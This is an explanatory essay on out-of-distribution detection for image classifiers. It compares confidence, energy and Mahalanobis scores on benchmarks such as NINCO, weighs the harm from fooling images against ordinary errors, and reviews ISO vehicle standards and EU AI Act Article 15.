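An OOD detector gives each picture $x$ a score $S(x)$ and accepts the picture only if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Scores that work on an already trained classifier are appealing because they need little computation and no retraining (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Three such scores illustrate the main options.

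The simplest is the classifier's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (−98, −99, −100) both give 67% confidence, but their energy scores are 2.4 and −97.6, so a threshold could reject a picture with the second set of logits. But the energy score does not help with the effect in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In the earlier example of a picture scaled up by a factor $a$, the score rises from 1.2 at $a = 10$ to 15 at $a = 500$, so the picture seems more familiar as it moves away from the data.

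The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and uses the features $h$ from just before the network's final layer. It measures how far those features are from the nearest class average:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features over the training pictures of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance within a class, which measures how much they normally vary. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. For example, a difference of 2 units from the average adds 1 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 4, and 16 if its variance is 0.25.

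Researchers usually choose the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution pictures. The false acceptance rate is then the share of OOD pictures that it also accepts:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{OOD pictures with } S(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all OOD pictures}}$$

The resulting threshold can be surprisingly low. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports a confidence threshold of 38% for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

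Liang and colleagues proposed another score, the average lead of the highest logit over the others, and found that it is usually larger for familiar pictures. But fooling images are made to give one class a large lead over the rest, so a check based on this score, like one based on softmax confidence, would probably accept them.

### Cleaning up the test pictures

Before comparing detectors, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the standard OOD test sets were really OOD by looking for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 400 random pictures from each set. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the pictures from a popular collection of places contained such an object, as did 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O.

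Good classifiers lose marks on such pictures. In one, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges behind a flying fox. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, so the answer was reasonable, but the test counted it as a failure to reject an unknown animal. Some of the failures on ImageNet-O described earlier were therefore probably correct answers, although about four-fifths of its pictures seem to be outside the classes.

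Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner collection called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, including cuttlefish, fireworks and crème brûlée. They inspected every picture themselves and discarded any that contained, or might have contained, an ImageNet object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of 400 synthetic pictures each. Some sets are entirely black, white or grey, and others contain coloured stripes or various kinds of noise. These pictures are much easier to reject than the photographs, so they suggest that a detector should be counted as failing a set if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures.

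### Results on photographs and on junk

They tested eleven scores on 26 classifiers. The table gives the false acceptance rate on NINCO's photographs, averaged over the 64 classes, for four of the classifiers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022. "Extra data" means the network first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with almost 22,000 classes.

| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
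|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, extra data | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt, extra data | 47.2% | 43.3% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | 64.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% |

The Mahalanobis score on the vision transformer did best of all the combinations, but on ResNet-50 it was the worst of the three scores. Higher accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably mean better rejection either. An EfficientNet that labelled 86.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, slightly more than the vision transformer did, accepted 87.4% of the NINCO photographs with the Mahalanobis score.

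Acceptance rates also varied widely between classes for the combination with the best average, the vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. It accepted none of the California pitcher plants but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often label as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which are often confused with bagels. Fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions in photographs, despite the resemblance. A similar network trained on the larger set of classes identified 92% of the same pictures as fur seals.

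This combination accepted none of the synthetic pictures, but it accepted 28% of NINCO's photographs of the sky. These are real images with little in them, so they may resemble some uninformative frames more closely than a pure black or white image does.

On ConvNeXt with extra data, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey picture, while softmax confidence accepted none. This may be because a picture without detail produces weak features that happen to lie near some class average. The 400 black pictures differ only in size and file format, so their 100% acceptance rate is close to a single failure repeated 400 times. Still, a covered or broken camera could also produce the same picture repeatedly.

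Softmax confidence was not always the safer choice for meaningless images. On BiT-M, another convolutional network trained with extra data, it failed on 11 of the 17 synthetic sets, while the Mahalanobis score accepted none of the pictures. On the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, softmax confidence accepted 60.5% of the pictures made of horizontal stripes. None of the synthetic pictures had been optimised to fool the network, so these tests do not measure resistance to an attacker. An attacker who knew the detector could search for a picture that the classifier labelled confidently and the detector accepted.

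These results mean that a developer has to test the exact combination of classifier and score, on both junk and photographs.

### Newer benchmark results

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from June 2026, shows that the ranking of scores can also reverse between kinds of picture. The Mahalanobis score accepted 42.8% of a collection of textures and softmax confidence accepted 60.9%, but on the NINCO photographs the figures were 78.8% and 56.9%. ViM, a score that combines features and logits, accepted only 10.5% of the textures but 62.3% of the NINCO photographs. A developer who tested these three scores only on textures would have picked ViM, which was worse than softmax confidence at rejecting the unknown objects in NINCO.

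The best results have improved. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) reports lowest false acceptance rates of 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, another collection chosen to avoid ImageNet's classes. On the study's new, harder test of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, the best detector accepted 65.0%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from whichever detector did best on that collection, whereas a developer must choose one detector before knowing which images it will receive.

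### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers

The usual threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet test photographs, so it cannot catch most natural errors. The vision transformer in the NINCO table misclassifies 14 of every 100 of these photographs, but a detector with this threshold rejects only five. Even if all five were misclassified, the detector would accept the other nine errors, or 64% of the total. For ResNet-50, which is less accurate, it would accept at least 74% of the errors. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but would also reject more correctly classified photographs.

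Many of the rejected pictures have correct labels. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs for which people had approved more than one label. Classifiers gave these photographs lower confidence than other familiar ones, and scores based on the logits separated them poorly from pictures of unknown objects. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may get low confidence because more than one label is correct.

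Unknown objects can also get high confidence. Across 14 classifiers, Li and colleagues found that scores based on the logits accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution pictures on average. On a collection of striped textures, these scores did no better than guessing. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that many of the striped pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class and so should be accepted. The result therefore may not show a particular weakness for patterns like those of 2014.

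Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fully solve the problem, because a classifier may never learn the features that would reveal an unknown object. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the Mahalanobis score rated a familiar picture as more familiar than a dog only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

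To estimate the best possible result for larger networks, researchers used the networks' features to train a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. The classifier had an advantage no real detector would have, because it was trained on the unfamiliar pictures it later had to reject. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on pictures from the internet, its ranking score on ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points short of perfect.

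Training a classifier to be less certain about unfamiliar pictures can also make it worse at recognising familiar objects. Outlier exposure, a method like ACET, trains with unrelated photographs instead of noise. In Li and colleagues' tests, it helped a small network reject most kinds of unknown object, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of objects it knew. A camera system trained this way might reject more unknown objects but recognise fewer cars in rain.

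Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a related criticism of the tests. An OOD benchmark rewards a detector for accepting any familiar picture, even one that the classifier labels wrongly. They proposed measuring the error rate among the accepted pictures instead:

$$\text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong labels with } S(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all labels with } S(x) \ge \tau}$$

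They averaged this risk over the full range of thresholds, so a lower figure means fewer uncaught errors. The table shows their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. In the last two rows, the test includes pictures that belong to none of the CIFAR-100 classes, and any label for such a picture counts as wrong.

| Test pictures | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 1.4% | 2.1% |
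| Known categories with unfamiliar members, such as a new kind of tree | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

The Mahalanobis score did better only when the pictures showed new classes. Jaeger and colleagues also tested on wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Across all their collections, none of the methods they took from the literature beat the softmax baseline over the full range of failures. Scores designed for OOD detection did best mainly when the new pictures were very different from the training data.

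This doesn't make softmax confidence good at catching errors. It only means that the alternatives were usually no better.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence less useful. With the usual 32-bit numbers, if one class scores far enough above the rest, its confidence rounds to exactly 1, and the software cannot rank these answers against each other. This happened to 82% of a vision transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10. Using 64-bit numbers raised the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 85.9% to 94.9%. A developer can make this change without retraining the network.

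### Training a separate check to predict failures

A network's features may contain signs of an error that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested this on VGGT, a model that works out camera positions and 3D shapes from photographs. VGGT is not a classifier, but it has the same practical problem, since the software that uses its output cannot distinguish a wrong camera position from a right one.

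They gave VGGT 903 difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial view and a ground view of the same gate. It made a serious error on 34.9% of them. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that uses VGGT's internal features to predict whether the answer is wrong. They tested the probe only on categories of photographs that were not in its training data.

The probe ranked a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success 93.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's own confidence. The gap was wider among the half of the pairs with the highest VGGT confidence, at 90.0% compared with 69.9%. If a system kept only the half of all pairs that the probe rated least suspicious, 3.8% of those would be failures, compared with 12.4% if it used VGGT's confidence.

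The gap is weaker evidence about classifiers than it seems, for two reasons. VGGT's confidence describes individual points in the scene and was not designed to measure errors in camera position, whereas a classifier's softmax scores the labels themselves. The probe was also trained on examples marked as failures, and VGGT's confidence was not.

Earlier attempts to train such a check for classifiers had mixed results. Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, an extra component that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. On ordinary test pictures from wildlife cameras, ConfidNet had an average risk of 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for softmax confidence.

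VGGT's probe did not work on every kind of failure either. Without retraining, it still predicted large rotation errors on photographs of landmarks, although there were only 22 of those. On indoor scenes, where most of VGGT's failures involved two cameras very close together, the probe did worse than guessing. A new probe trained on the indoor scenes reached 91%, so VGGT's internal features did contain information about these failures that the first probe had not learned to use. A developer would therefore have to collect failures of each important kind, including ones from the cameras and places where the system will be used.

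### The cost of false alarms

The usual 95% threshold is convenient for comparing detectors, but it would be a poor setting for a video camera. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. If all of them are good, rejecting 5% means

$$30 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.05 = 5{,}400$$

false alarms an hour, or three every two seconds.

Most rejections would also be mistakes if bad frames were rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is bad and the detector wrongly accepts 16.9% of bad frames, the best recent figure for NINCO. In an hour, it would correctly reject about 90 frames and wrongly reject about 5,395, so fewer than 2% of its rejections would be correct.

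The detector would have to accept more than 99.999% of good frames to reduce the false alarms to one an hour. That requires a lower threshold, which would also make it accept more bad frames. The published false acceptance rates therefore do not apply at the settings many camera systems would need.

A system can instead wait for several rejections in a row. If each good frame had an independent 5% chance of rejection, three in a row would occur about 13 times an hour, and ten in a row almost never. But neighbouring frames are similar, so a detector that rejects one good frame will often reject the next. Waiting for ten frames also takes a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres.

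### Simple checks on image quality

A system can catch some junk without a neural network. It can measure the average brightness to detect a frame that is almost all black or white, and the variation between pixels to detect a uniform one. These checks would have rejected the black, white and grey pictures that the Mahalanobis score accepted on ConvNeXt.

Sharpness is slightly harder to measure. A common method compares each pixel's brightness $I$ with its four neighbours:

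$$L_{i,j} = I_{i+1,j} + I_{i-1,j} + I_{i,j+1} + I_{i,j-1} - 4I_{i,j}$$

The variance of $L$ over the whole picture is high if the picture has many sharp edges and zero if it is uniform. Noise also raises it. Independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel adds $20\sigma^2$ to the variance of $L$, with $4\sigma^2$ from the four neighbours and $16\sigma^2$ from the central pixel. A covered lens with slight sensor noise could therefore look sharper than a clear view of a smooth road. Static and fooling images made of crisp stripes would easily pass this check.

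Good pictures can also fail these checks. A clear view of a white lorry close to the camera is bright and nearly uniform, and a night scene is mostly dark. To avoid rejecting them, a system could look at changes over time, because dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the frame while the scene behind it moves. Tesla's degradation detection is a more complex check of this kind, and NHTSA's investigation shows that such a check can miss glare and fog.

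These checks are unlikely to catch natural errors, most of which occur in pictures of normal quality. Srinivasan and Nordström tried to predict VGGT's failures from sharpness and succeeded 57.7% of the time, not much better than guessing. They also found that features from either photograph alone were poor predictors, because the difficulty usually came from how the two views fitted together. Similarly, an alligator photograph that a classifier labels a cliff can be bright, sharp and correctly exposed.

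### What to do after a rejection

Bitterwolf and colleagues list three responses to a rejected picture: asking a person, moving to a safe state, or making no prediction. The best response depends on the application. A program that sorts holiday photographs can leave a picture unlabelled, and a phone can ask for a PIN, but a moving car must still respond to whatever is in front of its camera.

The right response also depends on why the image was rejected. If the frame is blank, the system has no camera view, so it should rely on other sensors, slow down or warn the driver. If the frame is clear but shows an unknown object, something may be in the way, so the system should discard the object's label but keep its position. A car has to brake for an animal on the road even if it can't identify the species. A detector that returns only "accept" or "reject" does not separate these cases, which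 is another reason to use different checks for blank frames and doubtful labels.

More views can help a great deal when there is time. Srinivasan and Nordström tested VGGT on 2,304 pairs of landmark photographs. It made rotation errors above 5 degrees on 3.6% of pairs when given two photographs at a time, but on only 0.3% of the same pairs when given 16 photographs of the landmark. A second picture from the same dirty camera would help much less, because the obstruction would still be there.

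Systems that combine many pictures may gain little from rejecting individual ones. In another test, Srinivasan and Nordström combined VGGT's answers with a method that tolerates some errors, and the average rotation error was 0.70 degrees. Discarding the 10% of pairs that the probe rated least reliable reduced it only to 0.66 degrees. A car's tracker may also work despite a single wrong label or missing frame, so rejection is more useful against errors that persist.

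Having a person review rejected images works only if rejections are rare, because nobody could review 5,400 frames an hour from one camera. Even a correct review did not prevent the police search at Kenwood High School. In a vehicle, the person also needs time to take over, and in the Tesla crashes the warnings came too late or not at all.

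## How should the risk be weighed against ordinary errors?

The usual way to compare risks is to multiply how often something goes wrong by how bad the result is. By that measure, fooling images matter very little unless somebody is attacking the system, in which case they could matter more than ordinary errors.

### An expected-harm formula

Safety engineers already weigh risk in roughly this way. ISO 21448, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for driving functions that depend on sensors, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (ISO, 2022). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the dangerous situation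 arises, and controllability is how well the people involved can still prevent harm.

For a classifier behind a camera, the expected harm per hour from one kind of input is

$$H = r \times c \times s \times L$$

Here $r$ is the number of such inputs per hour, $c$ is the chance that the classifier makes a confident error on one, $s$ is the chance that later checks all miss the error, and $L$ is the loss from an error they all miss.

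The table applies the formula to a car. All the numbers are invented, and every surviving error costs the same, so $L = 1$.

| Input | Rate per hour | Confident error | Survives later checks | Harmful errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard natural scene | 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Uninformative frame | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Fooling image | 0.000001 | 90% | 50% | 0.00000045 |

A fooling image is the most dangerous input in the table, with a 45% chance of causing harm, compared with 5% for an uninformative frame and 0.1% for a hard natural scene. But the car meets a fooling image only once in a million hours, so hard natural scenes cause about 220,000 times as much harm in total. Fooling images would cause as much harm only if the car met one about every four and a half hours.

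Fooling images would therefore still come last even if the invented rate were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The order of natural errors and errors on uninformative frames is much less certain. Glare can last for minutes, so comparing successive frames may not remove the error. Fog also impairs the driver's view, which makes the driver less likely to catch the error. If 30% of errors on uninformative frames survived instead of 10%, they would cause 0.15 harmful errors an hour and overtake natural errors. The same would happen if each did slightly more than twice as much harm as a natural error.

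The failure rates of separate checks can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, as an example in ISO 21448 shows. A car with driver assistance steers wrongly, the driver is not paying attention, and a cabin camera that should notice the inattention misses it. If drivers are inattentive 10% of the time and the camera misses 10% of inattentive drivers, 1% of steering errors get past both checks. If the low sun that caused the steering error also blinds the camera, 10% get past.

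### An unattended door

The order can change completely where people are trying to defeat the system. For example, a door might open when a camera recognises a listed person, with no guard present. A harmful error here is opening the door to someone who is not on the list. The numbers for this example are also invented.

| Input | Rate per hour | Confident error | Survives later checks | Harmful errors per hour |
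|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted person who happens to pass | 1 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 |
| Uninformative frame | 1 | 0.01% | 100% | 0.0001 |
| Fooling image | 0.1 | 20% | 100% | 0.02 |

Fooling images now cause 20 times as much harm as natural errors. An uninformative frame rarely opens the door, because the software has to find a face first. The 20% success rate is the most doubtful figure, because the pattern would have to match a particular person through a real lens. But even at 1%, fooling images would cause as much harm as natural errors.

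The table still exaggerates what a defence against fooling images would achieve, because an intruder can switch to another method, such as holding up a photograph. If the number of attempts stays the same and intruders always choose the method $m$ with the highest success rate $q_m$, the harm is

$$H = r \times L \times \max_m q_m$$

If a photograph works 15% of the time, a perfect defence against fooling images reduces the harm only from 0.02 to 0.015 per hour, because an attacker can use a photograph instead. A check for depth would probably do more, since both are flat and it could reject either.

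Malware detectors have a similar weakness. According to Gilmer and colleagues, designers often assume that a motivated attacker can fool the detector, and use it where attackers have little economic reason to try. By the same reasoning, a door that protects something valuable should not rely on an image classifier alone.

### The case for concern

The argument for treating these errors as serious is that a classifier cannot detect when an image gives it no evidence for any class, an attacker chooses how often to exploit this, and one successful pattern can work many times.

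Hein and colleagues consider it a minimal requirement that a classifier should not be confident on inputs far from its training data. Such an input should make a car's system turn to other sensors, or make a doctor in a hospital check the diagnosis, but a classifier with unjustified high confidence triggers neither response.

This is a sound objection to using softmax confidence as the only safeguard. But a complete system may also have an object detector, an image-quality check and other sensors, so it can sometimes detect missing evidence even if the classifier cannot. Fooling images are also poor evidence of how often the classifier is wrongly confident, because a search can find very rare cases. Hein and colleagues' requirement is therefore most relevant to uninformative frames, and testing it on them requires images from dirty, dazzled and broken cameras.

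The second step concerns $r$. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune warned in 2014 that people might exploit these errors deliberately, in which case the past rate is a poor guide to the future one. If a fleet drives $N$ hours without meeting a fooling image, and the rate is constant, then with 95% confidence

$$r < \frac{3}{N}$$

Three million hours without an incident would put the rate below one per million hours. But this calculation assumes that future conditions will match past ones, which would stop being true if someone published a pattern that fools the classifier. It also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident.

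Gilmer and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. High confidence may be a reasonable sign of a correct label on ordinary photographs but worthless on pictures made to produce it. They add that developers may miss such failures when measuring errors on ordinary test data.

An attacker does not fully control the rate, though, because making the patterns takes effort and simpler methods often work just as well. The second step is therefore strong for an unattended door or an upload system but weak for a typical stretch of road.

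The third step follows from Goodfellow's view that security depends partly on whether an error is repeatable. If a million cars each drive for one hour a day, and 500 of them pass a poster with a fooling pattern, the fleet meets the pattern 0.0005 times per hour of driving, 500 times the rate in the first table. With the same chances of error and survival, the pattern causes 0.000225 harmful errors per hour. Natural errors still cause about 440 times as many.

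That average does not show that all 225 errors a day happen in the same place. Natural errors are spread over the whole road network, and neighbouring cars may make different ones. Cars with identical software could all brake at the same poster, so an expected-harm figure understates the disruption.

Reuse also helps the defender, because a carmaker that obtains the poster could retrain the classifier and update every car. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can test new patterns against each update.

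### The case for working on common errors first

Gilmer and colleagues come closest to the opposite view, although they were criticising research on small-perturbation examples and took unconstrained attackers seriously. Their question of whether a defence addresses something likely to happen to a real system also applies to fooling images.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs and with road signs on pedestrians' shirts anyway. Detectors sometimes miss unaltered signs too, so the control system has to stay safe when they do. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving one object in a picture made a detector miss or mislabel other objects, and they suggest that resistance to such natural changes deserves more work.

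This argument is stronger for missing objects than for false ones. A car might cope with a missing stop sign by looking for crossing traffic at every junction, but that would not prevent it from braking for a sign that does not exist. The shirts are a closer comparison, because a car that can ignore a sign on a pedestrian might also ignore one on a poster.

Fooling images hardly ever occur in use, as far as anyone knows, and there is no confirmed case of an attacker using one against a camera system. Uninformative frames are much more common, and they preceded several of the Tesla crashes under investigation. The rarity of fooling images is therefore not a reason to dismiss all confident errors on meaningless pictures.

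Whether effort is better spent elsewhere depends on how much harm each piece of work prevents, as well as on the size of the problem. In the invented car example, a classifier that makes a tenth fewer natural errors prevents 0.01 harmful errors an hour. A check that catches 80% of the harmful errors on uninformative frames prevents 0.04, and may be easier to build. A perfect defence against fooling images prevents 0.00000045 an hour.

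A defence against fooling images might also make a classifier worse on ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on unaltered signs. By the formula, if a defence raised the chance of a confident error on a hard natural scene from 1% to 1.01%, it would add 0.001 harmful errors an hour, more than 2,000 times the number it could prevent. At the unattended door, where fooling images cause most of the harm, the same defence could be worthwhile.

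The experiments count against one possible argument for more work on fooling images, which is that they are a symptom of a general fault, so fixing them would also reduce common errors. Adversarial training, which makes high-scoring images more recognisable, did not help on ImageNet-A, and the detector that rejected every blank and noisy picture accepted nearly all the fur seals.

Confident errors on unrecognisable images are still informative, because networks rely heavily on texture in both striped fooling images and ordinary photographs. Reducing that reliance could help with both. The experiments show only that testing a network's resistance to one kind of input is a poor substitute for measuring its errors on another.

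### What the vehicle standards cover

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that cause danger even though nothing in them is broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system makes a natural error by mistaking a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and brakes. In another, ice blocks a sensor, and the driver or the automated system has to respond.

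The standard excludes electronic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cybersecurity threats. It refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which would probably include showing a doll's head to a cabin camera.

These divisions depend on the cause of a problem, so identical images can be treated differently. A blank frame from a failed image sensor falls under ISO 26262, while the same frame from an iced-over lens falls under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also covers a camera misreading an ordinary logo as a speed limit, but if someone puts up that logo to deceive cars, it is an attack. A printed pattern may not exploit a "security vulnerability" in the usual sense, however, since nobody has broken into the car's software.

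Sorting by cause helps a manufacturer to assign responsibility, but it could leave several teams each handling part of the classifier's behaviour. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compares how such standards cover five properties of a network: generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. A good result for "robustness" would not show whether the tests used fog, static or altered photographs.

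ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to evaluate the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios. An acceptance criterion might be a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. Turning that into a target for a classifier requires something like the formula above, with a measured value for each term. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that, for more automated cars, the standard suggests breaking the overall target down into targets for components but is vague about how.

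A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO standards to AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes it as directly confronting the unpredictable behaviour of AI on out-of-distribution inputs. But the introduction to the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), says that AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore concentrates on how a manufacturer should build a safety argument for a particular system, and leaves the analysis of hazards to other standards.

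ISO's August 2024 draft of the specification had a section on out-of-distribution data and another on confidence calibration. Both were in an annex marked "informative", meaning that it offered guidance but set no requirements. ISO's stated scope for the published version covers faulty outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, and does not mention attacks.

The rules may become more specific. ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision. In October 2026, it was also at an early stage of developing *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms for a series of standards on AI in vehicles.

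### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act covers accuracy, faults and attacks in one article, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 15*. High-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist unauthorised people's attempts to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, through measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

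That last phrase covers both fooling images and small-perturbation examples, because it depends on the input's purpose, not how it was made. The table shows where each kind of input fits best in the vehicle standards and Article 15.

| Text | Natural error | Uninformative frame | Fooling image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Outside its scope if nothing is faulty | Covered if an electronic fault causes it | Outside its scope |
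| ISO 21448 | Covered | Covered if weather or dirt causes it | Excluded if it counts as a cybersecurity threat |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Covered if it exploits a security vulnerability |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy | Resilience to errors and faults | Resistance to attacks |

Article 15 sets no numerical limits and does not explicitly require a system to detect when it has no evidence. A company could, for example, state its system's accuracy on clear photographs without telling customers how it performs on blank frames. The article leaves such measurements to later benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues also found shortcomings in the article's provisions and hoped their analysis would help the people writing the technical standards.

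Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Some face recognition cameras will fall under the earlier date, but a door scanner that visitors use knowingly will not necessarily do so.

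Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Both are in Section B of Annex I, a group of products that the EU regulates mainly through separate laws for each industry. According to the 2026 regulation, those laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. For aircraft, this leaves the details to aviation law and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which publishes technical guidance on that law. The regulation also moved machinery into this group, so amended machinery rules, due to apply by August 2028, will cover a camera that stops a factory robot when a person approaches.

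A company that sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private building could therefore install a face recognition camera in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15's requirement to resist deliberately misleading images.
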